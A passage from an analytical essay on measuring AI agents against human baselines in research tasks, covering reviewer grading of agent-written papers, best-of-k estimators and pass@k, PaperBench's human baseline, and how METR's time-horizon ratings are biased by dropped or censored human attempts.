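Many research questions have no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned to researchers who had already worked on such questions. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data that differs from what it was built for.

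The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 for model calls, GPUs and full internet access. It could not look up the findings, because they were not online. The original authors then graded its papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The persona paper got a 2 and the tabular one a 1. The agent did all the engineering without help, and its first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But it rejected the ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and wrote up the negative results. On the tabular question, it tried several signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues reran the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and found nearly all the same weaknesses.

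This study judges the agent's work against a standard of acceptance, applied by people who had answered the same question themselves, rather than against measured human performance. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing power, and no other researchers got the same question and six days to answer it. The reviewers also didn't score the original papers, so there is no human score to compare with the agent's scores of 2 and 1. The grades show that the agent's work fell well short of what these reviewers would accept at a top conference, but not that a person would have done better in six days.

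Kirgis and colleagues argue that the agent would not have succeeded with more time. It left more than half of its budget for model calls unspent on both questions, and the reviewers criticized its judgement rather than the number of experiments it ran. This is good evidence against the objection that the agent had too few resources, but the study still has no human attempts to compare with the agent's.

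Acceptance at a conference is also an unreliable standard. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The original authors knew their subjects much better than ordinary reviewers do. However, they also knew that an AI had written the papers, may have preferred their own approach, and were coauthors of the study. These possible biases would have made a borderline score hard to interpret, but they are less likely to explain scores of 1 and 2. An AI reviewer that saw only the agent's finished papers also supports the low scores, since it never accepted a draft and raised many of the same objections. But it had no good papers to review, so it may reject everything.

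In *ARE-bench*, Lin and colleagues include a requirement that the user never stated only if a competent researcher could have inferred it from the project at that point. This researcher is hypothetical, so GPT-6.1-Sol's completion of 66.2% of tasks is measured against a checklist rather than human performance. Real researchers might also miss some items.

In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists set the standard before they saw any AI-written papers. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions each follow-up had to meet. Nine agents wrote a total of 135 papers, and an AI judge found none that met every condition.

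How poorly the agents appear to perform depends on the scoring rule. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, satisfied 84% of the conditions specific to each follow-up, but only 27% of its papers met at least 90% of the conditions for scientific success, and none met all of them. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and could have favoured its own papers.

To check the judge, the researchers asked the scientists to assess three AI-written follow-ups to each original paper. The judge agreed with all 41 of their judgements about whether a paper had achieved its aim. On criticisms of scientific quality that the rubric covered, it agreed only 64% to 69% of the time, depending on the averaging method. None of the follow-ups had met every condition, so the agreement shows that the judge can recognise failure but leaves its ability to recognise success untested.

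Fixing the conditions in advance stops graders from changing the standard to suit a particular paper. But the follow-ups are new and no scientist has yet carried one out, so nobody knows how long a person would need to meet every condition, or whether a competent scientist's paper would also fail under the same strict rule.

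## What does the best of several attempts measure?

One failed attempt doesn't show that a scientist or an agent can't do the work, since another might go better. Evaluators often allow for this by collecting several attempts at a task and counting only the best. The human score of 41.4% on PaperBench, for example, averages the best of three attempts at each paper. The best attempt usually scores well above the average, so comparing people's best-of-3 score with an agent's average score favours the people.

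### Estimating best-of-k from a few attempts

Expected best-of-k is the highest score from k independent attempts, averaged over indefinitely many repetitions. An evaluator who has more than k attempts can estimate it by taking the highest score in every possible group of k attempts and averaging the results.

Suppose five attempts at a task receive normalised scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.2 (invented figures). There are ten ways to choose three of these attempts. The highest score is 1.2 in six of the groups, 0.7 in three and 0.4 in one. The best-of-3 estimate is the average of these highest scores, (6 × 1.2 + 3 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.97, while the mean of the five scores is 0.54.

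For n scores sorted from lowest to highest, x(1) to x(n), the general formula is:

best-of-k = sum over i from k to n of [C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)] × x(i)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The score x(i) is the highest in a group of k when the other k − 1 scores all come from the i − 1 scores below it, which can happen in C(i − 1, k − 1) ways.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repeats of the whole experiment, the estimates would average out to the true expected best-of-k. This is because every group of k attempts is a fair sample of k attempts, which requires the attempts to be independent and to come from one distribution. Attempts aren't independent if the agent can read notes from its earlier runs, and they don't come from one distribution if a newer model replaces the agent's model halfway through. The formula also needs n to be at least k.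 Estimating best-of-10 from five attempts, for example, would require an assumption about scores higher than those observed.

Simulating the best of three attempts by repeatedly drawing three of the five scores at random gives too low an estimate if each score is put back before the next draw. In the example this gives 0.87 instead of 0.97, because the simulation can draw the same attempt more than once. It draws three different attempts 48% of the time, and the best of them averages 0.97. Another 48% of the time it draws only two different attempts, so the result is a best-of-2, which averages 0.80. In the remaining 4% it draws one attempt three times, for an average of 0.54. The error shrinks as the number of attempts grows, but baseliners usually make few attempts. Drawing without putting scores back removes the error.

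Even the unbiased estimate depends heavily on the top score, which has a weight of k/n, here 60%. If the best attempt had scored 0.9 instead of 1.2, the mean would fall by 0.06 and the best-of-3 estimate by 0.18. A scoring error of the same size on that attempt would shift the estimate just as much. The heavy weight also makes it harder to put a confidence interval around the estimate.

When attempts can only pass or fail, best-of-k becomes the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, known as pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python programs. Kulal and colleagues had used the measure in 2019 by generating exactly k programs per problem, which can give very variable results. Chen and colleagues instead generated 200 programs for each of 164 problems, counted the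 number c that passed, and estimated:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of groups in which every attempt fails. The formula for continuous scores reduces to this one when every score is 0 or 1. The researchers warn that the simpler 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the observed pass rate, is biased. It is equivalent to putting each attempt back before drawing the next. For an agent that succeeds in three of eight attempts, the unbiased formula gives a pass@3 of 82% and the simpler one gives 76%.

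Best-of-k also assumes that someone can recognise the best attempt. A version called Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one program per problem and 77.5% with the best of 100. To get that gain, a user would need the hidden tests that show which program works. When the researchers instead chose the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, the success rate was 44.5%, which is about a sixth of that gain over a single program.

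On some research tasks, it is easy to pick the best attempt. Someone who writes three faster versions of a program, for example, can time them and keep the fastest. On PaperBench, neither people nor agents see the marking scheme, so nobody knows which attempt is best until after grading. The human best-of-3 score is therefore what a laboratory would get from three PhDs if it could tell whose replication was the most complete.

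The best settings for an agent also depend on k. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature, which controls how random the output is, was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for the best of 100. More randomness produces more varied programs, and failed attempts don't lower the score when only the best one counts. An agent tuned for its average score may therefore do worse on best-of-k than it could. People can also take bigger risks when they know that only their best attempt counts.

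### Several people or several runs

Taking the best of three people's attempts partly means picking the most skilled person, whereas three runs of an agent with the same model, software and instructions differ only by chance.

In an invented example, people's scores on a task follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The agent's scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of three draws from a normal distribution is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Similar constants for other values of k give these expected scores:

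| Attempts | Best of k people | Best of k agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

The agent is clearly ahead when each side gets one attempt, but the people are ahead when each gets three. Both results are correct, but they apply to different situations. An organisation that can hire only one person, chosen at random, would do better with the agent, but if it can hire three and recognise the best work, it would do better with the people.

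The comparison changes again if one person makes all three attempts. Suppose the people's standard deviation of 0.3 has two independent sources: differences in skill, with a standard deviation of 0.24, and luck on the day, with a standard deviation of 0.18. (The squares add up, and 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.3².) One person's attempts differ only by luck, so the best of three would average 0.65. That is below the agent's 0.68, although the best of three different people would average 0.75.

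Three attempts by one person are the closest human counterpart to three runs of one agent, but they are hard to collect. A person remembers the first attempt, so the second isn't independent, and each extra attempt at an eight-hour task costs another day's pay. Evaluators therefore usually get one attempt per person on each task and cannot separate skill from luck. It is easier to change the agent side of the comparison and use one run from each of several different agents.

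### The PaperBench baseline

PaperBench provides one of the few real best-of-3 baselines for multi-day research work. Starace and colleagues had eight participants make twelve attempts, three at each of four papers, so some participants must have worked on more than one paper. The leading attempt on one paper ended at 24 hours, so the 48-hour result covers only the other three. *DeepCode* (2025), which presents a system for turning papers into code, identifies those three as papers on simulation-based inference, reinforcement learning and keeping language models on topic. The 48 hours include time when a participant's machine ran experiments unattended, for example overnight.

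The marking scheme for each paper is a tree of requirements, which the organisers wrote with one of the paper's authors. Each branch ends in a single requirement that a submission either meets or fails, and each of these three papers has between 121 and 437 of them. Some requirements concern whether the code is correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper's. The score at each branching point is a weighted average of the scores below it, and the score at the top is the final result. Before grading, the organisers run the submission on a fresh machine to distinguish results the code produces from results someone typed into it.

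Counting the best of three attempts and weighting by importance, people met 72.4% of the requirements for writing code, 20.4% of those for running it and 8.9% of those for matching results. Their total of 41.4% therefore doesn't mean that they reproduced 41.4% of the findings.

An automated judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini graded the work. The researchers tested it by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts on partial replications of five papers. Its F1 score was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random marking gets 0.49. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that were correct with the share of met requirements that it passed. The judge's F1 was 0.94 for matching results but only 0.72 for code, where people earned most of their points.

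The people's lead over o1, 41.4% against 26.6%, compares a best of three with an average over three runs. Starace and colleagues don't publish the individual scores behind the 26.6%, which presumably comes from runs of 36 hours. They do publish them for 12-hour runs of the same agent:

| Paper | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based inference | 22.0% | 4.3% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 22.0% |
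| Reinforcement learning | 29.0% | 37.3% | 27.6% | 31.3% | 37.3% |
| Keeping models on topic | 13.2% | 17.6% | 10.9% | 13.9% | 17.6% |
| Average | | | | 20.0% | 25.6% |

Taking the best run instead of the mean raises the average by 5.6 points. If it did the same for the longer runs, o1 would score about 32% and the people's lead would shrink from 15 points to 9. More than a third of the reported lead would then have come from summarising the people's scores and o1's scores differently.

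The published graph has error bars for o1 but not for people. After the first week, only one person was still working on each paper, so there was no spread between people to measure. It is also impossible to calculate the average participant's score at 48 hours and compare it with o1's average.

Starace and colleagues call the best of three attempts an "expert" score. On average, the best of k people chosen at random from a pool outranks k/(k + 1) of that pool. This is 75% for three people, and reaching 95% would take 19. Even in a pool as strong as PaperBench's, the best of three is closer to a good member of the pool than to a leading specialist.

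### How choosing the winner biases the score

In another invented example, three people score 20%, 18% and 10% after a week and would reach 35%, 45% and 30% if they all continued to 48 hours. Only the first continues, so the study reports 35%, although the best of three would have been 45%. If grading is accurate, stopping the others early sometimes lowers the result and never raises it.

The size of this bias depends on how well early scores predict final ones. If both are normally distributed and have correlation r, the early leader of three attempts finishes on average 0.85 × r standard deviations above the mean, while the eventual best finishes 0.85 above it. With a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.7, the leader finishes 5.9 points above the mean and the eventual best 8.5, so the reported score would be about 2.5 points too low. Nobody knows the correlation for PaperBench,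 because the trailing attempts stopped. An early comparison could favour someone who starts coding quickly over someone who studies the paper carefully.

Grading errors inflate the highest of several grades. If three attempts are equally good but each grade has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest grade will be 4.2 points too high on average. If quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest grade averages 9.5 points above the mean, while the quality of the best attempt averages 8.5. An evaluator can remove this inflation by independently regrading the attempt with the highest grade and reporting only the second grade. In this example, the second grade would average 7.6 points above the mean, which is slightly too low as a measure of the best of three because the attempt with the highest first grade isn't always the best one.

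The PaperBench judge's errors could be about this large. Its grades differed from human graders' grades on 17% of requirements. If its errors were independent and equally likely in both directions, and all requirements had equal weight, the score for one of these three papers would typically be off by two to four points. Unequal weights would make the error larger.

In PaperBench's human baseline, the organisers chose the leaders after a week and graded their later work separately for the reported score. Lucky grades in the first week could have led the organisers to choose the wrong person, but they would inflate the 48-hour score only if the judge repeated the same mistakes on unchanged code. Stopping people early is therefore a bigger concern here than inflated grades, and 41.4% is more likely to underestimate than overestimate what the best of these three participants would have reached.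 Lucky grades can inflate o1's 25.6% directly, because the same grades are used to pick its best runs and to calculate their average.

### Newer agents against the same human score

Later work often repeats the human figure without explaining how it was measured. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces the benchmark by comparing the original best agent's 21% with the 41% achieved by PhDs. The 21% is an average over 20 papers and three runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the 41% is based on the best of three attempts on three papers. The choice of papers hardly matters here, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4% on the same three papers. Its best runs on them averaged 23.1%.

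For newer agents the choice matters more. The same study tests AiScientist, a system in which several specialised agents coordinate through shared files, with two different underlying models. It also tests Codex, now the name of OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.5. Each had 24 hours per paper and apparently made one attempt. The study publishes a score for every paper, so the three that people attempted can be averaged separately:

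| System | Simulation-based inference | Reinforcement learning | Keeping models on topic | Average of these 3 | Average of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 52.9% | 14.1% | 32.3% | 33.1% | 29.5% |
| AiScientist, Gemini-3-Flash | 46.3% | 35.2% | 20.1% | 33.9% | 30.5% |
| AiScientist, GLM-5 | 49.5% | 29.0% | 14.8% | 31.1% | 33.7% |
| Best of the three systems | 52.9% | 35.2% | 32.3% | 40.2% | 37.5% |

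AiScientist with GLM-5 has the highest average over 20 papers but the lowest over the three papers used for the human baseline. Its 20-paper average of 33.7% is about 8 points below the human score of 41.4%, but the gap on the same three papers is 10 points. For Codex, using the same three papers narrows the gap from 12 points to 8.

The last row is the closest counterpart to the human baseline because it takes one attempt from each of three different systems and keeps the best on each paper. It scores 40.2%, almost the same as the human score of 41.4%, although no single system gets above 34%. The human best-of-3 score can also combine different people's attempts on different papers, so it may be higher than any one participant could have achieved across all three.

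This near-tie is weak evidence that the 2026 systems had caught up with the people. The agents' grades came from a judge built on GPT-5.4 instead of o3-mini, and one judge may be stricter than the other. Single runs also vary widely, as o1's scores of 4.3% and 22.0% on the same paper show, and any lucky grades raise the scores in the best-of-three row. But the comparison shows that the 8- to 10-point human lead over each system comes largely from comparing the best of three different people with a single agent.

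*DeepCode* makes the stronger claim that its system surpasses human experts. It uses PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant that grades only the code requirements, without running the submission. On the same three papers, DeepCode averaged 75.9% over three runs, with a stated uncertainty of 4.5 points, against 72.4% for the best human attempts. Comparing the agent's average with a human best of three is, if anything, unfair to the agent. But the people were working on the full task, so they also had to spend time getting experiments to run and checking the results. The 3.5-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the agent's score alone, and the judge is least reliable on code requirements. The study supports the claim that DeepCode writes replication code about as completely as these participants did, but it doesn't show that DeepCode replicates papers better. Starace and colleagues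 found that o1's scores on Code-Dev and the full benchmark were only weakly correlated, at 0.48.

The two variants are easy to confuse because both produce a percentage under the PaperBench name. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agent scored 73.7% on the code-only variant, averaged over all 20 papers with one run each, against 73.5% for DeepCode. Neither figure should be compared with the human score of 41.4%. *ReproAgent* also mixes the variants when it compares scores on individual papers. It sets a simple agent's scores of 16.6% and 24.8% on two papers against its own agent's code-only scores of 67.8% and 76.9%. The simple agent's scores exactly match Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the full benchmark, so part of the apparent gain of more than 50 points comes from easier grading. Averaged over all 20 papers, the same Claude agent scored 21.0% on the full benchmark and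 35.4% on the code requirements alone.

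## What happens to attempts that fail or run out of time?

When evaluators pick the best of several attempts, the ones they discard still have scores. But when they fix the score and measure time, an attempt that never reaches the success threshold has no completion time. Kwa and colleagues drop such attempts and estimate each task's length from the times of people who finished it. This makes long tasks look shorter than they are, which shortens the measured time horizons of agents that can do them.

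### From completion times to a time horizon

A task's rating is the geometric mean of its successful completion times. Kwa and colleagues prefer it to the ordinary mean because people's times on a task are roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. A person is then as likely to take more than three times the median as less than a third of it. The geometric mean estimates the median of such times by averaging their logarithms and converting the result back into hours. It also predicts agents' success better than the ordinary mean does. According to METR, using the ordinary mean would make the averages about 25% longer.

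The ratings then go into a formula for the agent's chance of success:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent succeeds at a task, and t is the task's rating. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, and the slope β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half.

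In terms of odds, the formula is p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^β. With a slope of 0.86, which is typical of METR's data, the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task length doubles. An agent with a two-hour time horizon would then succeed at 36% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 24 minutes.

To find h and β, METR looks for the values that make the agent's actual results most probable. As METR (2026) explains in a post on its modelling assumptions, this means maximising the sum over all tasks of

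w × [S × log p + (1 − S) × log(1 − p)]

where S is the share of the agent's attempts that succeeded and w is the task's weight, one over the square root of the size of its family. Until March 2026 the calculation also included a penalty on steep slopes, which METR now regards as a mistake. Removing it lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Exam designers use a similar formula in item response theory, but they estimate each question's difficulty from the test-takers' answers. METR fixes difficulty in advance as the logarithm of human time, so the agents' results cannot correct a bad rating. Rating only the long tasks too short distorts the slopes as well as the time horizons.

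### The attempts METR leaves out

The main text of the 2025 paper lists 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 of them successful. An appendix lists the same 286 successes but only about 460 attempts, all on HCAST. The paper doesn't confirm it, but most of the other hundred or so were probably RE-Bench attempts, which could not count as successes because they had a time limit instead of a target score. If so, people succeeded in about 62% of their HCAST attempts, rather than the 51% implied by the main text. The true rate may be slightly higher, because the 460 seem to include attempts that METR discarded for other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

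Kwa and colleagues dropped failed attempts because using them properly would have required a curve for each task showing how the chance of success grows with time worked, and that takes far more attempts than they could collect. They also thought that many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI agent, such as missing expertise or a pay scheme that rewarded giving up.

Some causes of failure also affect agents, and the researchers give guessing as an example. Suppose a task has two plausible approaches and only one works. Half of the people choose the right one and finish in two hours, and the rest fail. The task is rated at two hours, so an agent that succeeds half the time looks like it has a two-hour time horizon. But the agent has succeeded only as often as the people did, and someone who had to try both approaches would have taken longer than two hours.

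The researchers expect dropping failures to cause the most bias on long tasks, and say they may therefore be underestimating how fast AI models improve.

### What an eight-hour limit does to the ratings

METR paid its baseliners for up to eight hours per task. An invented example shows how much such a limit could matter, even if everyone works diligently until time runs out. In the example, completion times are log-normal, and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.78, which METR estimated from successful attempts. About two thirds of people would then finish within a factor of 2.2 of the median time.

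| True median time | Share who finish within 8 hours | Rating from finishers only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |
| 32 hours | 4% | 5.9 hours |

For the eight-hour task, the limit falls at the median, so only the faster half of people finish. The lower half of a bell curve averages 0.80 standard deviations below the middle, which is 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.62 on the logarithmic scale. The finishers' geometric mean is therefore 8 × e^(−0.62), or 4.3 hours. Only the fastest fifth finish the 16-hour task, in about 5.2 hours. For even longer tasks, the ratings hardly rise, because no finisher can take longer than eight hours.

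*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* makes the same point with two hypothetical tasks. One takes people from 1 to 10 hours and the other from 1 to 100, with every time in each range equally likely. Their medians are 5.5 and 50.5 hours. But among people who finish within eight hours, the times for both tasks are spread evenly between one and eight, so both get a rating of about four hours. Only the share of people who finish in that time differs, at 78% for the first task and 7% for the second, and that share isn't used in the rating.

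An agent that succeeds at half of the tasks in the table that truly take eight hours would appear to have a time horizon of roughly 4.3 hours. The bias also makes progress look slower. If the true time horizon of the best agents rose from one hour to eight, that would be three doublings, or 21 months at a doubling time of seven months. The measured time horizon would rise from one hour to 4.3, just over two doublings, so the doubling time would appear to be ten months. This distorts forecasts more than an error that affects all tasks equally. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving every time horizon would delay the arrival of month-long time horizons by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

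The eight-hour limit probably had little effect on the 2025 results, since the best model then had a time horizon of 110 minutes and the table shows only a small error for two-hour tasks. It matters more for current models, although the limit was not absolute and a few of METR's tasks have measured times well above eight hours. In the enlarged suite, METR (2026) relied mostly on estimates for tasks of eight hours or more, so any bias there depends on how its researchers made those estimates. Random error in the ratings works in the other direction, because the tasks with the longest ratings tend to be ones rated too high by chance. METR expects this to inflate the longest time horizons.

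### Keeping the unfinished attempts

When a person runs out of time after eight hours, their attempt still shows that the task would have taken them longer than eight hours. Statisticians call such an attempt censored. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, combines censored attempts with finished ones.

For log-normal times with median m and spread s, a finished attempt of t hours enters the calculation through the probability density at t. An attempt censored after c hours enters through the probability of needing more than c hours:

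1 − Φ((log c − log m) / s)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The estimated median is the value of m that makes the finished and censored attempts together most probable.

In the table's 16-hour example, 19% of people finish within eight hours. On a bell curve, 19% of cases lie more than 0.89 standard deviations below the median. The standard deviation here is 0.78 on the logarithmic scale, so the median is 0.89 × 0.78 = 0.69 above the eight-hour limit on that scale. Since 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, the median is twice eight hours, or 16 hours. With enough attempts and the right spread, we can calculate the correct median from the share of finishers alone.

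The method also helps with small samples. Suppose three of five people finish in 3, 5 and 7 hours and two run out of time after 8. The finishers' geometric mean is 4.7 hours. Counting the other two as finishing in 8 hours raises it to 5.8, which is still too low because both needed longer. With the spread set to 0.78, the survival model gives 7.4 hours. The median of all five is close to that, at 7 hours, and requires no assumption about the distribution. When fewer than half finish, the median lies beyond the time limit, and the estimate depends on completion times still following a log-normal distribution there, where nobody has observed them.

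METR acknowledges that survival analysis would lengthen its ratings, but chose not to use it because baseliners often failed for irrelevant reasons. If someone who has never programmed a GPU fails a GPU task after eight hours, a survival model treats the failure as evidence that the task is long. That is correct for estimating how long a random member of METR's pool would take, but misleading for estimating how long a suitable expert would take.

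A more serious problem is that survival analysis assumes people who stop early would have needed about as much further time as those who carry on. A fixed time limit satisfies this assumption because it stops everyone at the same point, and interruptions unrelated to the task also satisfy it. The assumption doesn't hold when people quit because they can see they are going to fail.

In an extreme invented case, half of the people can do a task in 4 hours and the other half would need 40, but the slower half realise this after an hour and quit. A standard survival model treats those who quit as typical of those who stayed. Everyone who stayed finished in 4 hours, so the task's rating stays at 4 hours, although the geometric mean for the whole group is 12.6 hours. METR's pay scheme encouraged this kind of quitting, so a survival model would probably correct only part of the bias in METR's ratings.

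Wrong answers don't fit the method either. Someone who submits a faulty program after an hour thinks they have finished, and it isn't clear how much longer they would have needed if they had noticed the fault.

An evaluator who doesn't know why people stopped can still put limits on the median completion time. Suppose that three people finish in 3, 5 and 7 hours and two quit after 1 and 2 hours. The median is 3 hours if the two would have finished just after they quit, and 7 hours if they would never have finished. That range is wide, but it requires no guess about why they quit. When more than half of the attempts fail, as often happened on METR's longer tasks, the median has no upper limit. Recording whether each person ran out of time, submitted a wrong answer or gave up would help. METR has screen and audio recordings from its HCAST baselines, and its reviewers noticed people giving up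 on tasks that seemed within their abilities, but the 2025 paper doesn't report how many did so.

### A time horizon for people

Kwa and colleagues did count failed attempts in another calculation, in which they fitted the same kind of curve to the baseliners' own success rates. They expected a 50% time horizon of around eight hours, the length of time people could be paid to work on a task, but the result was about 1.5 hours.

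Part of this gap comes from the ratings. In the table above, half of the people finish the task whose true median is eight hours, but that task is rated at 4.3 hours. Even baseliners who never gave up would therefore have a time horizon of about 4.3 hours on this scale. The remaining drop to 1.5 hours would have to come from people who gave up, submitted wrong answers or lacked the right skills.

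Kwa and colleagues consider the figure artificially low because many failures seemed to result from the pay scheme. They wrote that, taken at face value, it would mean the best models were less than seven months from surpassing people. The same paper reports a time horizon of 110 minutes for o3, which is already longer than the human figure, but few people would conclude that o3 was a better engineer than METR's contractors over a working day.

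The researchers are probably right about the direction of the error, but nobody knows its size. If all of the roughly 174 unsuccessful or discarded HCAST attempts were failures, and half of them failed for reasons unrelated to the task, leaving out that half would raise people's overall success rate from 62% to 77%. But some of the remaining attempts must have been real failures, and a rating based only on successes is calculated as if people never fail.

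A person who can work for 40 hours will complete more long tasks than one who has to stop after eight, so a human time horizon only has a clear meaning when the time limit is stated.

### Comparing success rates at each task length

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes replacing the fixed 50% success threshold with the success rate that people achieve at each task length. An agent's human-relative time horizon is then the task length up to which it succeeds more often than people.

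If h_a and β_a are the time horizon and slope of the agent, and h_p and β_p those of the people, setting the two success rates equal gives the crossing point t*:

log t* = (β_a × log h_a − β_p × log h_p) / (β_a − β_p)

GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 minutes (the essay's more exact figure) for METR's baseliners. GPT-5 was more reliable than the baseliners on shorter tasks, but its success rate fell faster as tasks got longer. The two were equal at about four and a half hours, where both succeeded around 36% of the time, and GPT-5 was less reliable on tasks longer than that.

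Progress looks much faster by this measure. According to the essay, human-relative time horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% time horizons over the same period. To support its objection to a fixed 50% success threshold, the essay cites the curve fitted to human results, which predicts that people would succeed at only about 3% of month-long tasks. That figure is consistent with a calendar month of 730 hours. For METR's working month of 167 hours, the curve predicts about 7%, which still supports the objection, although no baseliner has attempted a task anywhere near that long.

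The measure becomes unstable when a model's slope is close to the baseliners', because the formula divides by the difference between the two. Each doubling of task length cuts the baseliners' odds of success by about 32%. It cut GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's odds by 44%, and that model's human-relative time horizon was 440 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released soon afterwards, had its odds cut by only 33%, and its human-relative time horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If its odds had fallen by 33.6% per doubling instead of 33.0%, with the same 50% time horizon, its human-relative horizon would have been roughly a thousand times shorter. The essay warns against taking the number literally and concludes only that Opus 4.5 had matched METR's existing baselines on tasks of practically any length.

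A flat slope can also be a sign of weakness, because failures on easy tasks flatten the curve. A commenter on the essay suspected that surprising failures of this kind explained Opus 4.5's result. METR later demonstrated the effect with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. When METR changed all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the fitted curve became steeper and the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Both changes bring the crossing point closer, so a model that never failed an easy task could get a shorter human-relative time horizon than one that sometimes did.

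The strongest objection to the proposal is that METR's baseliners set too low a bar. They had an incentive to abandon hard tasks, so an agent can beat their success rate without matching a motivated engineer. The time limit lowers the bar further. On the human curve, the chance of success on a 16-hour task is 22%. In the invented example, an eight-hour limit leaves 19% of people able to finish a 16-hour task, even if nobody quits. The low success rate on the longest tasks may therefore be a poor measure of what people could do with enough time.

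The essay accepts that the baselines are weak, but argues that imperfect human data are still a better guide to human-level performance than a fixed percentage with no human data behind it. To test how much the weakness matters, it raises the people's success rate at 16 hours and recalculates the date at which AI models would overtake them at every task length:

| People's success rate at 16 hours | Projected date |
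|---|---|
| 22% (from METR's data) | 2 September 2026 |
| 50% (assumed) | 28 December 2026 |
| 80% (assumed) | 16 April 2027 |

The projected date moves by less than eight months, but the result for an individual model can change completely. With the people's rate at 50%, Opus 4.5's human-relative time horizon drops from 800,000 years to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to that of well-motivated people, so we cannot tell from this method whether Opus 4.5 was ahead of them on a typical working day's task.

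The dates are also less robust than they look, because they come from fitting a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, to a small number of models. The fit leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and by the essay's own account, the statistical case for a hyperbola is sensitive to which models are included. Extending the trend in the models' slopes instead gives a date around 2029, with wide error bounds. The two stronger baselines change only how quickly people's success falls with task length. Under both, people still fail 7% to 8% of one-minute tasks, which is hard to believe of motivated professionals. Raising the human success rate on short tasks as well would make the dates even later.

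The proposal has one clear advantage over a fixed success rate: it compares people and agents on the same tasks, so underestimating a task's length affects both curves. An evaluator could keep that advantage and avoid the unstable crossing point by comparing success rates directly within a range of task lengths, such as four to eight hours. The evaluator would still need people with enough time and a good reason to finish.

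## Where do reference times come from when nobody has finished the task?

METR's January 2026 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, of which 26 have an estimated human time and five have a measured one. The older suite had 14 such tasks, six of them with measured times. Long tasks matter most for new agents, because they are the only tasks that can show the limits of an agent that completes nearly everything shorter.

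Cost is the main obstacle to measuring reference times. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong essay, gives the example of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Two attempts at each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, which the essay estimates would cost more than a million dollars. That is over $310 an hour, more than METR pays even with its largest bonus, but failed attempts would add many hours to the total.

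METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), has an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks with far longer estimated human times than those in the original suite, as well as open-ended work such as designing a new AI evaluation that METR's staff would find useful.

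### How METR makes an estimate

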